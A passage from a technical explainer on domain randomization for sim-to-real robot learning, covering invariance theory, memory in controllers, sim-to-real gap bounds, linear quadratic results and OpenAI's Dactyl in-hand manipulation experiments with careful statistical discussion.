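In words, each action earns the same expected reward from both states and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot washing dishes. Kitchens with the same dishes in the same places are bisimilar whatever their wallpaper. Two whole worlds M and M′ are bisimilar, written M ∼ M′ here, if they match once equivalent states have been grouped together. If an intervention I turns world M into M_I, the theorem is

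$$M_I\sim M\;\Rightarrow\;I\ \text{is valid}$$

where "valid" means that the intervention improves generalization.

Bisimulation also accounts for future rewards, which the first theorem leaves out. A robot has to maximize its return over time, and the direct causes of the immediate reward are not enough for that. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy needs only the reward's causal ancestors, meaning its causes, their causes and so on.

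### Where the assumptions fail

A camera-guided arm meets few of the first theorem's conditions. The distance between hand and target is not a linear function of their coordinates, and a reward for touching the target is a step function. The learner receives pixels and must infer from them that there are objects such as a table. Mozifian and colleagues also did not intervene on every variable. They varied the background's color and the table's color and texture but kept the appearance of the arm and target fixed. The theorem could therefore explain their results but does not guarantee them.

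The proof of the validity theorem relies on the fact that an intervention leaves the causes of the reward intact if it does not act on the reward or on the dynamics that determine future rewards. Such an intervention keeps the correct behavior correct, but it may not improve learning. Repainting a wall outside the camera's view, for example, produces a bisimilar world and has no effect. Mozifian and colleagues themselves warn that changing irrelevant factors, or changing relevant ones too much, can harm transfer. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that randomization helped when the random training scenes were close enough to the test scenes, but that the most distant scenes gave about the same success as no randomization.

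An intervention can also help even if the changed world is not bisimilar to the original, as varying the table's height did in Jin and colleagues' real-robot trials. Mozifian and colleagues list mass and friction among the features to randomize, but their second theorem does not cover these either, because a heavier object responds differently to the same push.

### What the average leaves open

Domain randomization normally maximizes the average return over many worlds and does not explicitly require invariance. When color is irrelevant and independent of everything else, a policy that ignores it can do as well on average as any other. Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, prove this for networks that process relevant and irrelevant features separately, showing that one of the best solutions ignores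 the irrelevant features. Other best solutions may still use them, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find the one that ignores them.

Some training objectives reward a network for keeping irrelevant features. Rabinovitz and colleagues studied contrastive learning, in which a network learns about objects by picking the true next frame of a video out of a batch of frames. If each video has its own random texture, the texture helps identify the right frame, so the network benefits from encoding it. To prevent this, they re-rendered the future frame with a different random texture, so that texture no longer helped identify it.

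With only a few training worlds, a network can also fit their peculiarities. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, measured this on a simple linear control problem. The policy received a full description of the system and 1,000 distracting readings, whose relation to the system differed in every world. In a new world, a controller that knew the true state had a cost of 32.1, while ordinary training on the combined cost gave a policy with a cost of 97.7 after two training worlds and 68.8 after ten.

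Their alternative, invariant policy optimization, keeps a separate policy for each training world but acts on the average of them. The algorithm adjusts each policy in turn to improve the return in its own world while the others stay fixed. Training aims for a point where changing any one policy would not improve the return in its world, so that the shared average is the best choice in every training world. The cost in the new world fell to 78.8 with two training worlds and 43.2 with ten.

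The gains were smaller in the other tests. In one simulation, an agent learned to fetch a key and open a door using red and green keys, then had to use gray ones. Its average reward was 0.80 with ordinary training and 0.85 with the invariant method, a difference well within the variation between ordinary training runs. In another simulation, a robot with a hook learned to open doors with almost no friction in the hinge. On the stiffest test doors, it succeeded 78% of the time with ordinary training and 81% with the invariant method. The robot's movements differed more than its scores. With the invariant method, it learned to hook the handle in all five training runs, but in three of the five ordinary runs it learned to push with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

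Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, argue that invariance matters only when the policy cannot observe everything that affects the reward. They consider one-step decisions and assume that training covers every observation that can occur later. That assumption fails when a robot is in a room with unfamiliar wallpaper, so an invariant policy can be useful there even if the camera shows everything that affects the reward.

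### An added penalty on two robot arms

Mozifian and colleagues' method, IBIT, adds a penalty based on bisimulation to ordinary reinforcement learning. Let z = φ(x) be the network's internal representation of image x. For random pairs of images i and j, training also minimizes

$$J(\phi)=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-\lvert\hat R_i-\hat R_j\rvert-\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2$$

R̂ is the predicted reward, P̂ is the predicted distribution of the next representation, W₂ measures the distance between two distributions, and γ discounts the future. The penalty is zero when the distance between two representations equals the difference in their rewards plus the discounted difference in what happens next. Two images of the same arm position over different tables have the same reward and the same future, so their representations should be the same. Images that call for different behavior can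 have different representations. Slaoui and colleagues' penalty needs two differently colored versions of the same scene. IBIT's penalty instead depends on learned predictions of reward and motion, so errors in those predictions can make it wrong.

A variant, IBIT-REx, adds a second penalty:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal R_1,\dots,\mathcal R_m)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathcal R_e$$

Here 𝓡ₑ is the error of the reward and motion predictions in world e. A large β pushes training toward predictions that are equally accurate in every world.

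The simulated tests used a Sawyer arm, which had to reach a target, press a button, open a window and close one. The policies received 84 × 84 pixel images and the robot's joint readings. Mozifian and colleagues compared their two methods, which use an invariance penalty, with two others that don't. DrQ had the same random scenes, crops and shifts, while SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had only the random scenes. Over ten training runs per method, the policies without a penalty did well in the training scenes but failed with new colors and textures. Both penalized methods generalized better, though which of them did best varied with the task and its settings. No method opened the window reliably in unfamiliar scenes. Removing either the random scenes or the crops and shifts hurt performance, so the penalty did not replace varied data.

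They then trained policies for a seven-joint Jaco arm in simulation, again with random backgrounds and tables, and ran them on the real arm without further training. The arm started from a random position and had to touch a target. IBIT succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, IBIT-REx in 7 and DrQ in 5. Ten trials per method are too few to rank them, because two policies with the same true success rate of 65% would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The researchers also tested only the best policy from each method. The real trials are therefore weak evidence that the penalty helps, and they can't show the effect of randomization because all three policies had trained on random scenes.

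Larger experiments by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) support the case for an explicit objective. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* compares two policies of the same basic design, trained on the same visually varied data. The second also learned to separate task-relevant features from those of the camera and surroundings. On familiar simulated scenes, both succeeded about 82% of the time. Across changes to cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, the first averaged 38.2% and the second 69.1%. The second policy also learned to predict a representation of the near future, so invariance may not explain the whole gain. A competing system did better under new lighting and backgrounds, but with new camera positions it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 68% for Kim and colleagues' method.

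Kim and colleagues also tested for reliance on spurious cues. During training, one group of tasks was always seen from the left and another from the right. When the views were swapped, an ordinary policy never completed the commanded task and often did one from the group it had seen from that view in training. Their method completed 58% of the commanded tasks and rarely made this mistake. It had also trained on more varied images than the ordinary policy, which probably contributed to the result.

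### Recoloring a red target

Causal methods still require someone to decide which features should be irrelevant. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of an arm that has to reach a red goal. They warn that an image transformation that changes the goal's color can make the image inconsistent with the reward.

If the table holds a red target and a blue block of the same shape, a random color change may turn the target blue and the block red. The simulator computes the reward from the objects' coordinates, so it still rewards the arm for reaching the original target. Another training image may look identical but have the target where this one has the block. A policy that relies on the image can't be right in both cases. The recoloring leaves the physics and the reward unchanged, but the theory also requires each image to determine the state behind it, and the recoloring breaks that condition.

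If the target is the only object on the table, the same color change is harmless and can even help, because the arm learns to rely on shape, as Tobin and colleagues' detectors did. Recoloring is therefore suitable for the task "reach the ball" but corrupts the task "reach the red object". When engineers choose what to randomize, they specify what the task does not depend on, and they cannot derive that choice from a theorem. A kitchen robot should ignore the pattern on a mug when it loads the dishwasher, but not when someone asks for the flowered mug.

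The features that stay fixed also matter. In Mozifian and colleagues' experiments, the target kept its appearance, and each task had a single goal. The policies also received joint readings, so a policy could in principle learn one hand position and ignore the image. DrQ's policies did use the image, since they failed in new simulated scenes where only the appearance had changed. However, this does not show whether any of the policies would have followed the target to a new place or chosen it over another red object. The training rewards were consistent with a goal defined by color, shape or position. Later maze experiments tested this ambiguity directly for shape and color. Mozifian and colleagues report that tasks with several goals were too hard for their policies to learn from images.

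## One controller for many possible physics

A puck's weight and friction change how a robot arm should push it, so a policy can benefit from adapting to them. Peng and colleagues compared policies trained with and without randomized physics, and with and without memory, on a puck-pushing task. They then ran the policies on a real Fetch arm without further training.

Each link of the simulated arm weighed between a quarter and four times its default mass, and the damping in each joint ranged from a fifth to twenty times its default. The main policy was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. During training, a second network estimated future rewards, using the true masses and friction from the simulator. The policy never received these values, so it could run on the real arm, where nobody knew them.

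| Training and memory | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics, no memory | 51% | 0% of 10 trials |
| Random physics, no memory | 83% | 67% of 12 trials |
| Random physics, short list of past states and actions | 87% | 70% of 20 trials |
| Random physics, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% of 28 trials |

Policies never succeeded without randomization and usually succeeded with it. The evidence that memory helps is weaker. With so few trials, a lead as large as the recurrent policy's would appear about one time in ten even if the policies in the second and fourth rows were equally good. The simulated results also favor the recurrent policy, though.

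Peng and colleagues also retrained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time. Holding the puck's friction constant during training cut success on the real arm to 48%. Holding the time between actions constant cut it to 29%, and removing sensor noise to 25%. For this arm, tolerance of variable timing and noise mattered more than tolerance of variable puck friction.

### The best single response

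The memoryless policy's difficulty already appears in a system with one unknown number. Let x be the puck's distance from the target, u the push, and b the distance the puck moves per unit of push. A controller without memory pushes in proportion to the distance:

$$x'=x+bu,\qquad u=-kx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x'=(1-bk)\,x$$

If b is known, k = 1/b removes the whole error in one step. If b varies from world to world and k has to be the same in all of them, the average share of squared error left after one step is

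$$\mathbb E\big[(1-bk)^2\big]=1-2k\,\mathbb E[b]+k^2\,\mathbb E[b^2]$$

This is smallest at k = E[b]/E[b²], where it equals 1 − E[b]²/E[b²]. The table gives the result when b takes one of two values with equal probability.

| Possible values of b | Best k | Error left on average | Error left in each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 36% and 4% |
| 0.1 or 1.9 | 0.55 | 45% | 89% and 0.2% |
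| −1 or 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% and 100% |

As the range widens, the best controller pushes more weakly. In the last row, a push that helps in one world does equal harm in the other, so the best controller does nothing. More training or a larger network would not change these figures, because x contains no information about b. Wide ranges therefore produce the overly conservative behavior that engineers complain of, even if the training works perfectly.

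Repeated correction partly makes up for this. With k = 0.8, each further step multiplies the error by 0.6 in one world and by −0.2 in the other, so the puck soon reaches the target in both. This may be why Peng and colleagues' memoryless policy did as well as it did. Repetition cannot help when b is −1 in one world and 1 in the other, because any fixed nonzero k makes the error grow without limit in one of them.

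### Pushing once to find out

A controller that stores its last push can calculate b. After any push u other than zero, b = (x′ − x)/u, and a second push of −x′/b removes the remaining error. Without noise, two steps are enough for every row of the table. The first push may go the wrong way. If k = 1 and b = −1, the error doubles before the second push cancels it.

Noise makes the first push harder to choose. If a random disturbance w also moves the puck, the estimate of b is wrong by w/u. A tiny test push then reveals almost nothing about b, while a hard one may send the puck far away. Control engineers call this trade-off dual control, and finding the best policy is generally intractable.

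Memory can help even if the controller never computes an estimate. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a\in\{-1.1,\ 1.1\}$$

Without control, x grows in magnitude by 10% at every step, and it changes sign each time if a is negative. A memoryless rule u = kx gives x′ = (a + k)x, which shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. No k achieves this for both values of a. Setting u to −0.21 times the previous step's x stabilizes both systems. Over two uncontrolled steps, x grows by a factor of a², or 1.21, for either sign of a, so pushing against the earlier value opposes the growth in both systems. The same rule responds differently to the current x in each system because the earlier x differs.

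A policy can be invariant to a table's color without performing worse, but invariance to b leaves between 20% and 100% of the squared error uncorrected in the examples above. OpenAI's robot-hand policies, which faced many unknown physical parameters, also had a memory.

### How far a randomized policy can fall short

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general theory in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They modeled randomized training as a latent Markov decision process, in which each episode takes place in one of several Markov decision processes and the policy isn't told which.

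Let V_m(π) be the expected return of policy π in world m over an episode of H steps, and let m* be the real world. The randomized policy, π_DR, is the one with the highest average return, as before. Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_{m^*}(\pi')-V_{m^*}(\pi)$$

The gap is the difference in total reward over H steps between the randomized policy and one designed for the real world by someone who knows its physics. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the gap cannot exceed H. If the gap is proportional to H, the robot keeps losing the same amount of reward per step, however long it runs.

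For n equally likely worlds, Chen and colleagues prove two upper bounds. If every pair of worlds behaves measurably differently for at least one state and action, the gap grows no faster than log³H. Without that condition, it is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{n^3H\log(nH)}$$

D is a limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, this bound on the total gap grows as √H, so it is only ten times larger for an episode a hundred times longer. They also show that for any policy there are sets of worlds in which the gap is at least of order √(DnH), so the √H growth cannot be improved in general.

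The proof doesn't require knowing what the randomized policy does. Chen and colleagues construct another policy, π̂, that experiments to narrow down the possible worlds and then acts accordingly. Suppose its gap is at most C in every world. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average gap cannot exceed that of π̂. No gap is negative, which gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{m^*}(\pi_{DR})\le\sum_{m=1}^{n}\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi_{DR})\le\sum_{m=1}^{n}\mathrm{Gap}_m(\hat\pi)\le nC$$

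π̂ needs memory because a policy that receives only the current state cannot narrow down the possible physics. Chen and colleagues conclude that no memoryless policy can make the worst-case gap grow more slowly than H.

The first inequality also holds only because m* is one of the n worlds in the sum. Chen and colleagues assume that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real world exactly, which is reasonable for an unknown mass but false when the simulator has structural errors. Their theorems explain how a policy can cope with unknown values of the simulator's parameters, but give no guarantee for a robot whose physics the simulator cannot reproduce under any setting. Later work on legged robots shows how much that can matter.

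The bounds are also loose. Ignoring constants, the √H bound is better than the trivial bound of H only when H is larger than n³, so even ten worlds would need episodes of more than a thousand steps. For infinitely many worlds, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that this probability is hardly ever large enough when parameters vary continuously. For Peng and colleagues' 95 parameters, even if a close world only had to have each parameter in the correct half of its range, the probability would be 2⁻⁹⁵ for independent, uniform draws. Their policy still worked on the real arm, so the theory does not yet account for such results. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) attributes the poor scaling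 partly to ignoring data from the real system, and studies randomization distributions fitted to such data.

### Doors that close and worlds that are rare

Chen and colleagues give two examples in which even the best randomized policy has a gap proportional to H. In the first, the robot faces n choices, each leading somewhere it can never leave. Only one choice leads to reward, and which one it is differs in each world. The robot can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the worlds, so it has to guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/n. Memory doesn't help because the robot gets information about which world it is in only after it has chosen. The theorems therefore require that the robot can always get back to any state, which isn't true when it can drop and break an object.

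The second example has no irreversible choices. There are 405 simulated worlds, and each episode lasts 100 steps. One action always gives half a point. The other gives less than a quarter of a point in every world except one, where it gives a full point. Trying the second action once loses more than a quarter of a point in each of 404 worlds, over 101 points in total, and gains at most 50 points in the remaining world. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. If the remaining world is the real one, the robot earns 50 points instead of 100, even though that world was among the simulated ones and the policy was allowed a memory.

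Worst-case training would choose differently. Hu and colleagues analyze a version that minimizes the largest gap instead of the average return:

$$\pi_{RT}=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{m}\ \mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi)$$

In the example with the rare world, if the payments are not noisy, a policy that tries the second action once and then keeps whichever action pays more has a gap below half a point in every world. Hu and colleagues prove that for linear systems with noisy observations, the gap of π_RT grows roughly as √(δH), where δ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. This bound doesn't depend on how likely training is to draw something close to the real system, but it does require the real system to be in the set and to be stable without control.

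Choosing a controller for the worst case can make it perform much worse in one world for a small improvement in another. If b is either 0.1 or 1.9, the worst-case choice is k = 1, which leaves 81% of the squared error in both worlds. The average-case choice, k = 0.55, leaves 89% when b is 0.1 and almost none when b is 1.9.

Intermediate objectives are possible. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, tested one called entropic risk:

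$$J_t(k)=\frac1t\log\mathbb E\big[\exp(t\,J(k,b))\big]$$

J is the cost in one world, and t sets how heavily the objective weights bad worlds. As t approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average cost, and as t grows, it approaches the cost in the worst world. With two worlds where b is 0.5 and 1.5, raising t would move the best k from 0.8 toward 1, where 25% of the squared error remains in both worlds.

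Safety limits raise the same issue, because a policy may respect a limit, such as one on collisions, on average across simulated worlds and still break it on the real robot. *SPiDR* (2025) derives an upper bound on the real system's constraint violations. If the bound's assumptions hold, a policy trained to keep this bound within the limit also stays within it on the real robot.

### Measuring first, then randomizing

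More precise results exist for linear systems, whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The linear quadratic regulator is the rule u = Kx that minimizes the long-run average of a cost quadratic in the state and the control effort. Engineers can compute it exactly if they know A and B. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose K when A and B are estimated from N experiments on the real system.

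They compared three methods. Certainty equivalence treats the estimates as exact. Robust control takes a region that very probably contains the true values and minimizes the worst-case excess cost over it. Domain randomization draws values uniformly from the same region and minimizes the average cost.

With enough data, certainty equivalence and domain randomization both have an excess cost of order

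$$\frac1N\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_\theta F^{-1}\big)$$

Here F measures how much information each experiment gives about the unknown parameters, and H_θ measures how quickly the cost rises with errors in their estimates. No method can achieve a better rate. The proven bound for robust control also shrinks as 1/N but is larger, and Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this difference reflects actual performance.

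Randomization matches the best rate only because its range shrinks as data accumulate. In the puck example, if b is either 1 − s or 1 + s, the best fixed k leaves a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of the squared error, which is close to s² when s is small. The uncertainty in an estimate shrinks as 1/√N, so if the range shrinks with it, the loss shrinks as 1/N. If the range stays at 0.5 to 1.5, the loss stays at 20% regardless of how much data is collected.

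With little data, robust control has an advantage. In Fujinami and colleagues' example, x is multiplied by 1.05 at each step without control, and control effort is heavily penalized, so the optimal regulator does little more than stabilize the system. If the experiments give an estimate of 1.01, certainty equivalence yields K = −0.0424. x is then actually multiplied by 1.0076 at each step and grows without limit. Robust control stabilizes the system for any range between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true value.

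Domain randomization shares some of this protection. In a linear quadratic problem, a controller that fails to stabilize some of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost if those systems have any probability of occurring. Minimizing the average therefore rules out such a controller, whereas in Chen and colleagues' example a policy could do poorly in the rare world because the loss there was at most half a point per step. Average-case training is more cautious when the reward penalizes failure more heavily. Peng and colleagues' reward never fell below −1 per step, so a policy could fail with an unusual puck and barely lower its average.

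Simulation results were consistent with this. On a system with three state variables, over 500 repetitions, randomization and robust control both achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, randomization overtook robust control and matched certainty equivalence. The low-data advantage has been proved only for robust control. The proof for randomization requires even more data than the one for certainty equivalence, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that a controller tuned to a broad range of values performs very badly near the true ones.

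### Whether training finds the best controller

These results concern the controller that minimizes the average cost, but training might not find it. Training usually uses policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts K in the direction that most reduces the average cost over a sample of systems. In their paper on policy gradient, Fujinami and colleagues gave the first proof that this method reaches the best K for the sample instead of getting stuck, provided that the systems are similar enough. This requirement is extremely strict, since the matrices of any two systems may differ by at most two millionths in the units of the proof.

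Policy gradient also needs a starting controller that stabilizes every sampled system. Their algorithm begins with weakened versions of the systems, which are stable without any control, and gradually restores the full dynamics while it improves K. In simulation it converged for pendulums whose mass and length varied by up to 25%, far beyond what the proof covers. The researchers found no case where large differences between systems prevented convergence when a single controller could stabilize them all. On a real rotary pendulum, the randomized controller kept the pendulum upright more often than a regulator computed from rough estimates of the physical parameters.

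In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) proved that a different algorithm can keep every sampled system stable at each update while steadily lowering the average cost. To prove that it also converges quickly to the best controller, they add an assumption about the shape of the cost. They also assume that one memoryless controller can stabilize all the systems, which is false when a can be either −1.1 or 1.1.

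Fujinami and colleagues extended the policy-gradient proof to controllers with several steps of memory. Their algorithm gradually lengthens the memory during training. The proof still requires the systems to be close together, but memory is most useful when they are far apart. The proof does not cover the example with a = ±1.1 that motivated the work.

Real machines have effects that none of these models include. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained two policies for a cart with a hinged pendulum, using an accurate model with fixed parameters. The balancing policy worked on the real cart and recovered when someone tapped the pendulum up to 14 degrees off vertical. The swing-up policy worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between nearly −10 and 10 volts in under a twentieth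 of a second. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within two seconds.

Xu and Tran's equations do not model a wheel slipping or breaking, whatever the values of mass, length and damping. They passed the motor commands through a filter that removes rapid changes. This protected the wheels by limiting what the policy could do, so the simulator did not have to model the damage. They also randomized the physical parameters over ranges that widened during training. The new policy swung the pendulum high enough for the balancing policy to take over in all their experiments.

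## Turning a block in a robot hand

A hand that turns an object is harder to simulate than a cart on a rail because its fingers keep touching the object and letting go. For its Dactyl system, OpenAI used domain randomization to train a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in the fingers, then ran it on a real hand without further training (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). In ten trials, the policy made between 1 and 50 successful turns in a row.

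OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. Twenty motors in its base move the joints by pulling on tendons. Someone placed the block on the palm, and a program chose a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the program chose another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) gave the same kind of task to a cheaper four-fingered hand. They point out that OpenAI only used targets with a flat face of the block pointing up.

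The policy received the target as an input, and every simulated world used the same reward:

$$r_t=d_t-d_{t+1}$$

Here d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. While the target stays the same, these rewards add up to the net reduction in angle, so rocking the block back and forth adds no net reward. Reaching a target added 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

### Separate networks for seeing and moving

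One network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary camera images, and another controlled the fingers. The vision network trained on a million simulated states, rendered with random lights and materials and slightly shifted cameras. The robot could be any color, but the block's hue varied by only 1% around its measured value. This narrow range makes sense if the network used color to tell the faces apart, because color would then be part of the task, as it was for the arm that had to reach a red target.

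The vision network's average error was 5.0 degrees and 9.3 mm on real images, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3.1 mm on simulated ones. Some of the extra error may have come from the tracking system that supplied the reference measurements. In early experiments the team mixed real images into the training data, but according to OpenAI, training on simulated images alone eventually did just as well. Using a white background and wiping the block between trials both helped.

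Every 80 milliseconds, the control network took in the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed, but no images. It chose one of 11 possible movements for each of 20 joint commands. The researchers trained this network separately from the vision network, so they could test it with either the cameras or a motion-capture system that followed markers on the block. The median score was 11.5 with cameras and 13 with markers. Both setups needed markers on the fingertips, so the camera version still depended on laboratory equipment.

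### Physics drawn around a calibrated hand

At the start of each episode, the training program drew new values for the physical parameters and kept them until the episode ended.

| Parameter | Random change |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | × 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the object and each robot link | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping | × 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Motor force gain | × 0.75 to 1.5 |
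| Joint limits | normal distribution, spread of 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | normal distribution, spread of 0.4 m/s² |

Most of the ranges are modest. The sideways changes in gravity are equivalent to tilting the hand by a couple of degrees, and the masses vary far less than in Peng and colleagues' simulated arm.

The randomization ranges could be modest because the team had measured the hand first. They recorded a few minutes of finger movements, replayed the commands in simulation and adjusted 264 values until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues found it important to center the ranges on realistic values, although OpenAI's summary stresses variety over realism. They did not test a policy trained without this calibration (system identification), so nobody knows how much it contributed to the success.

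### Slack, delay and lost markers

Some of the hand's behavior lay outside the simulator altogether. The simulator turned each joint directly, whereas the real motors pull on tendons that go slack. When a motor reverses, it has to take up the slack before the joint moves, an effect called backlash. Andrychowicz and colleagues added a variable s for the state of the slack, from −1 (taut in one direction) to +1 (taut in the other):

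$$s'=\big[\,s+a\,\delta\,\Delta t\,\big]_{-1}^{+1}$$

The brackets keep the result between −1 and +1. A command a first moves s toward the limit that matches its direction, and the joint stays still until s reaches that limit. The constant δ sets how fast s moves. The researchers measured δ for each joint and direction, then varied it between episodes. This rule let them randomize backlash, previously a structural error, as another parameter.

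They dealt with other missing effects in the same way:

- Each motor had a 50% chance of responding one step (80 milliseconds) late throughout an episode. The length of a step also varied slightly, and the commands contained noise.
- The motion-capture system sometimes lost sight of a fingertip. In simulation, markers disappeared at random for a second at a time, and a fingertip's reading froze when another finger or the block came too close to its marker.
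- Small random forces pushed the block. They did not imitate any particular effect, but stood in for whatever the simulator still lacked.

Even then, the simulated fingertips were rigid, while the real ones were made of soft rubber.

Researchers still use similar additions. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) lists random disturbances, delays of up to 150 milliseconds, and lost readings, which are replaced with the last known position. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), the training program randomly left some joints following an old command, much as real motors do when they lag or miss a command. This improved transfer more than any other measure the researchers tested.

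The alternative is to simulate the tendons themselves. In *Aero Hand Open*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) modeled the route of every cable in a seven-motor hand and trained a policy to spin a cube. The policy worked on the real hand without further training, after the researchers had adjusted the hand's resting pose and range of movement. Even with this much more faithful model, the cube took about 55 seconds to make a full turn on the hardware, compared with about 12 seconds in simulation.

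### Removing one group of randomizations at a time

To find out which randomizations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies and gave each ten trials on the real hand. They tracked the block with motion capture, and they alternated between policies so that wear on the hand would not favor any of them.

| Training | Median | Individual trials | Failures per attempted turn |
|---|---|---|---|
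| All randomizations | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 | 5% |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 | 6% |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 22% |
| No unmodeled effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 22% |
| None | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 48% |

The last column divides failures by turns attempted. With all randomizations, for example, the hand made 188 successful turns and failed 9 times, since one trial reached the limit of 50 turns without failing. Small differences in reliability greatly affect the length of a run. If every turn succeeds with the same probability q, the chance of making at least k turns in a row is qᵏ. The chance of ten in a row is about 63% at a 5% failure rate, but only 8% at 22%.

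This simple model also explains why the trials vary so much. A constant failure rate of 5% would give scores a standard deviation of about 16, and the actual standard deviation was 17. Runs of 1 and 50 can therefore come from the same policy on the same hand under the same conditions.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the median, though they are enough to detect large differences. For the policy trained with all randomizations, a 98% confidence interval for the median runs from 4 to 41. When each of its trials is compared with each trial of the policy trained without physics randomization, it has the longer run in about 82 of the 100 pairs. Equally good policies would differ that much only about 2% of the time. For the policy trained without unmodeled effects, the figures are 85 pairs and about 1%. So both the hand-written effects and the random masses and friction mattered, but the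 trials don't show which mattered more. They also don't separate the effects of backlash, delay and random forces, because the researchers removed these together.

The policy trained without observation noise did about as well as the full policy, which did better in only 54 of the 100 pairs. Motion capture is very precise, so there was little real noise. With the less accurate vision network, leaving out the noise in training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. This fits the explanation, although a difference of this size would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

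The researchers also trained only one policy for each row of the table. More trials would give a better estimate for that policy, but would not show how much results vary between training runs. They report that training was almost always stable. A real hand can also change over time, and OpenAI's later rerun of the full policy scored far lower.

Small samples remain common in this field. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that, among those that reported the number of real trials per condition, the most common number was ten. He calculates that even with 20 trials each, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 as the usual number of trials in robot manipulation. OpenAI's ten trials were more informative than ten passes or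 failures would have been, because OpenAI counted the successive turns in each trial. Some of the differences it found were also very large.

### The remaining gap, and the cost of narrowing it

The policy trained with all randomizations had a median score of 50 in simulation and 13 on the robot. Scores were capped at 50, so the simulated median does not show how reliable the policy was there. The mean scores were 43.4 and 18.8. Under the constant-failure model, these means correspond to a failure in about 0.6% of simulated turns and 5% of real ones. Randomization made the policy usable on the robot, but by this estimate the policy still failed roughly eight times as often there as in simulation.

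Randomization also made training much longer. Without it, the policy learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated experience. With everything randomized, the policy needed about 100 years to perform as well. On OpenAI's 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors, that meant 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. Most of the extra time was spent learning to handle varied physics.

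Training soon required less computing power. Handa and colleagues trained their best policies on eight graphics processors, without the large cluster, because their simulator also ran on graphics processors. Their system tracked the block with three cameras and no markers. It outperformed OpenAI's camera version and did about as well as OpenAI's marker version, but the comparison is inexact because the robot hands were different.

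### Memory and the size of the block

Like Peng and colleagues' best policy for the puck, the control network had a recurrent memory. In simulation with randomization, according to OpenAI, it made about twice as many turns as a policy without memory. Without randomization, the two learned equally fast and did equally well. Memory therefore helped only when the physics varied, which is good evidence that the policy adapted.

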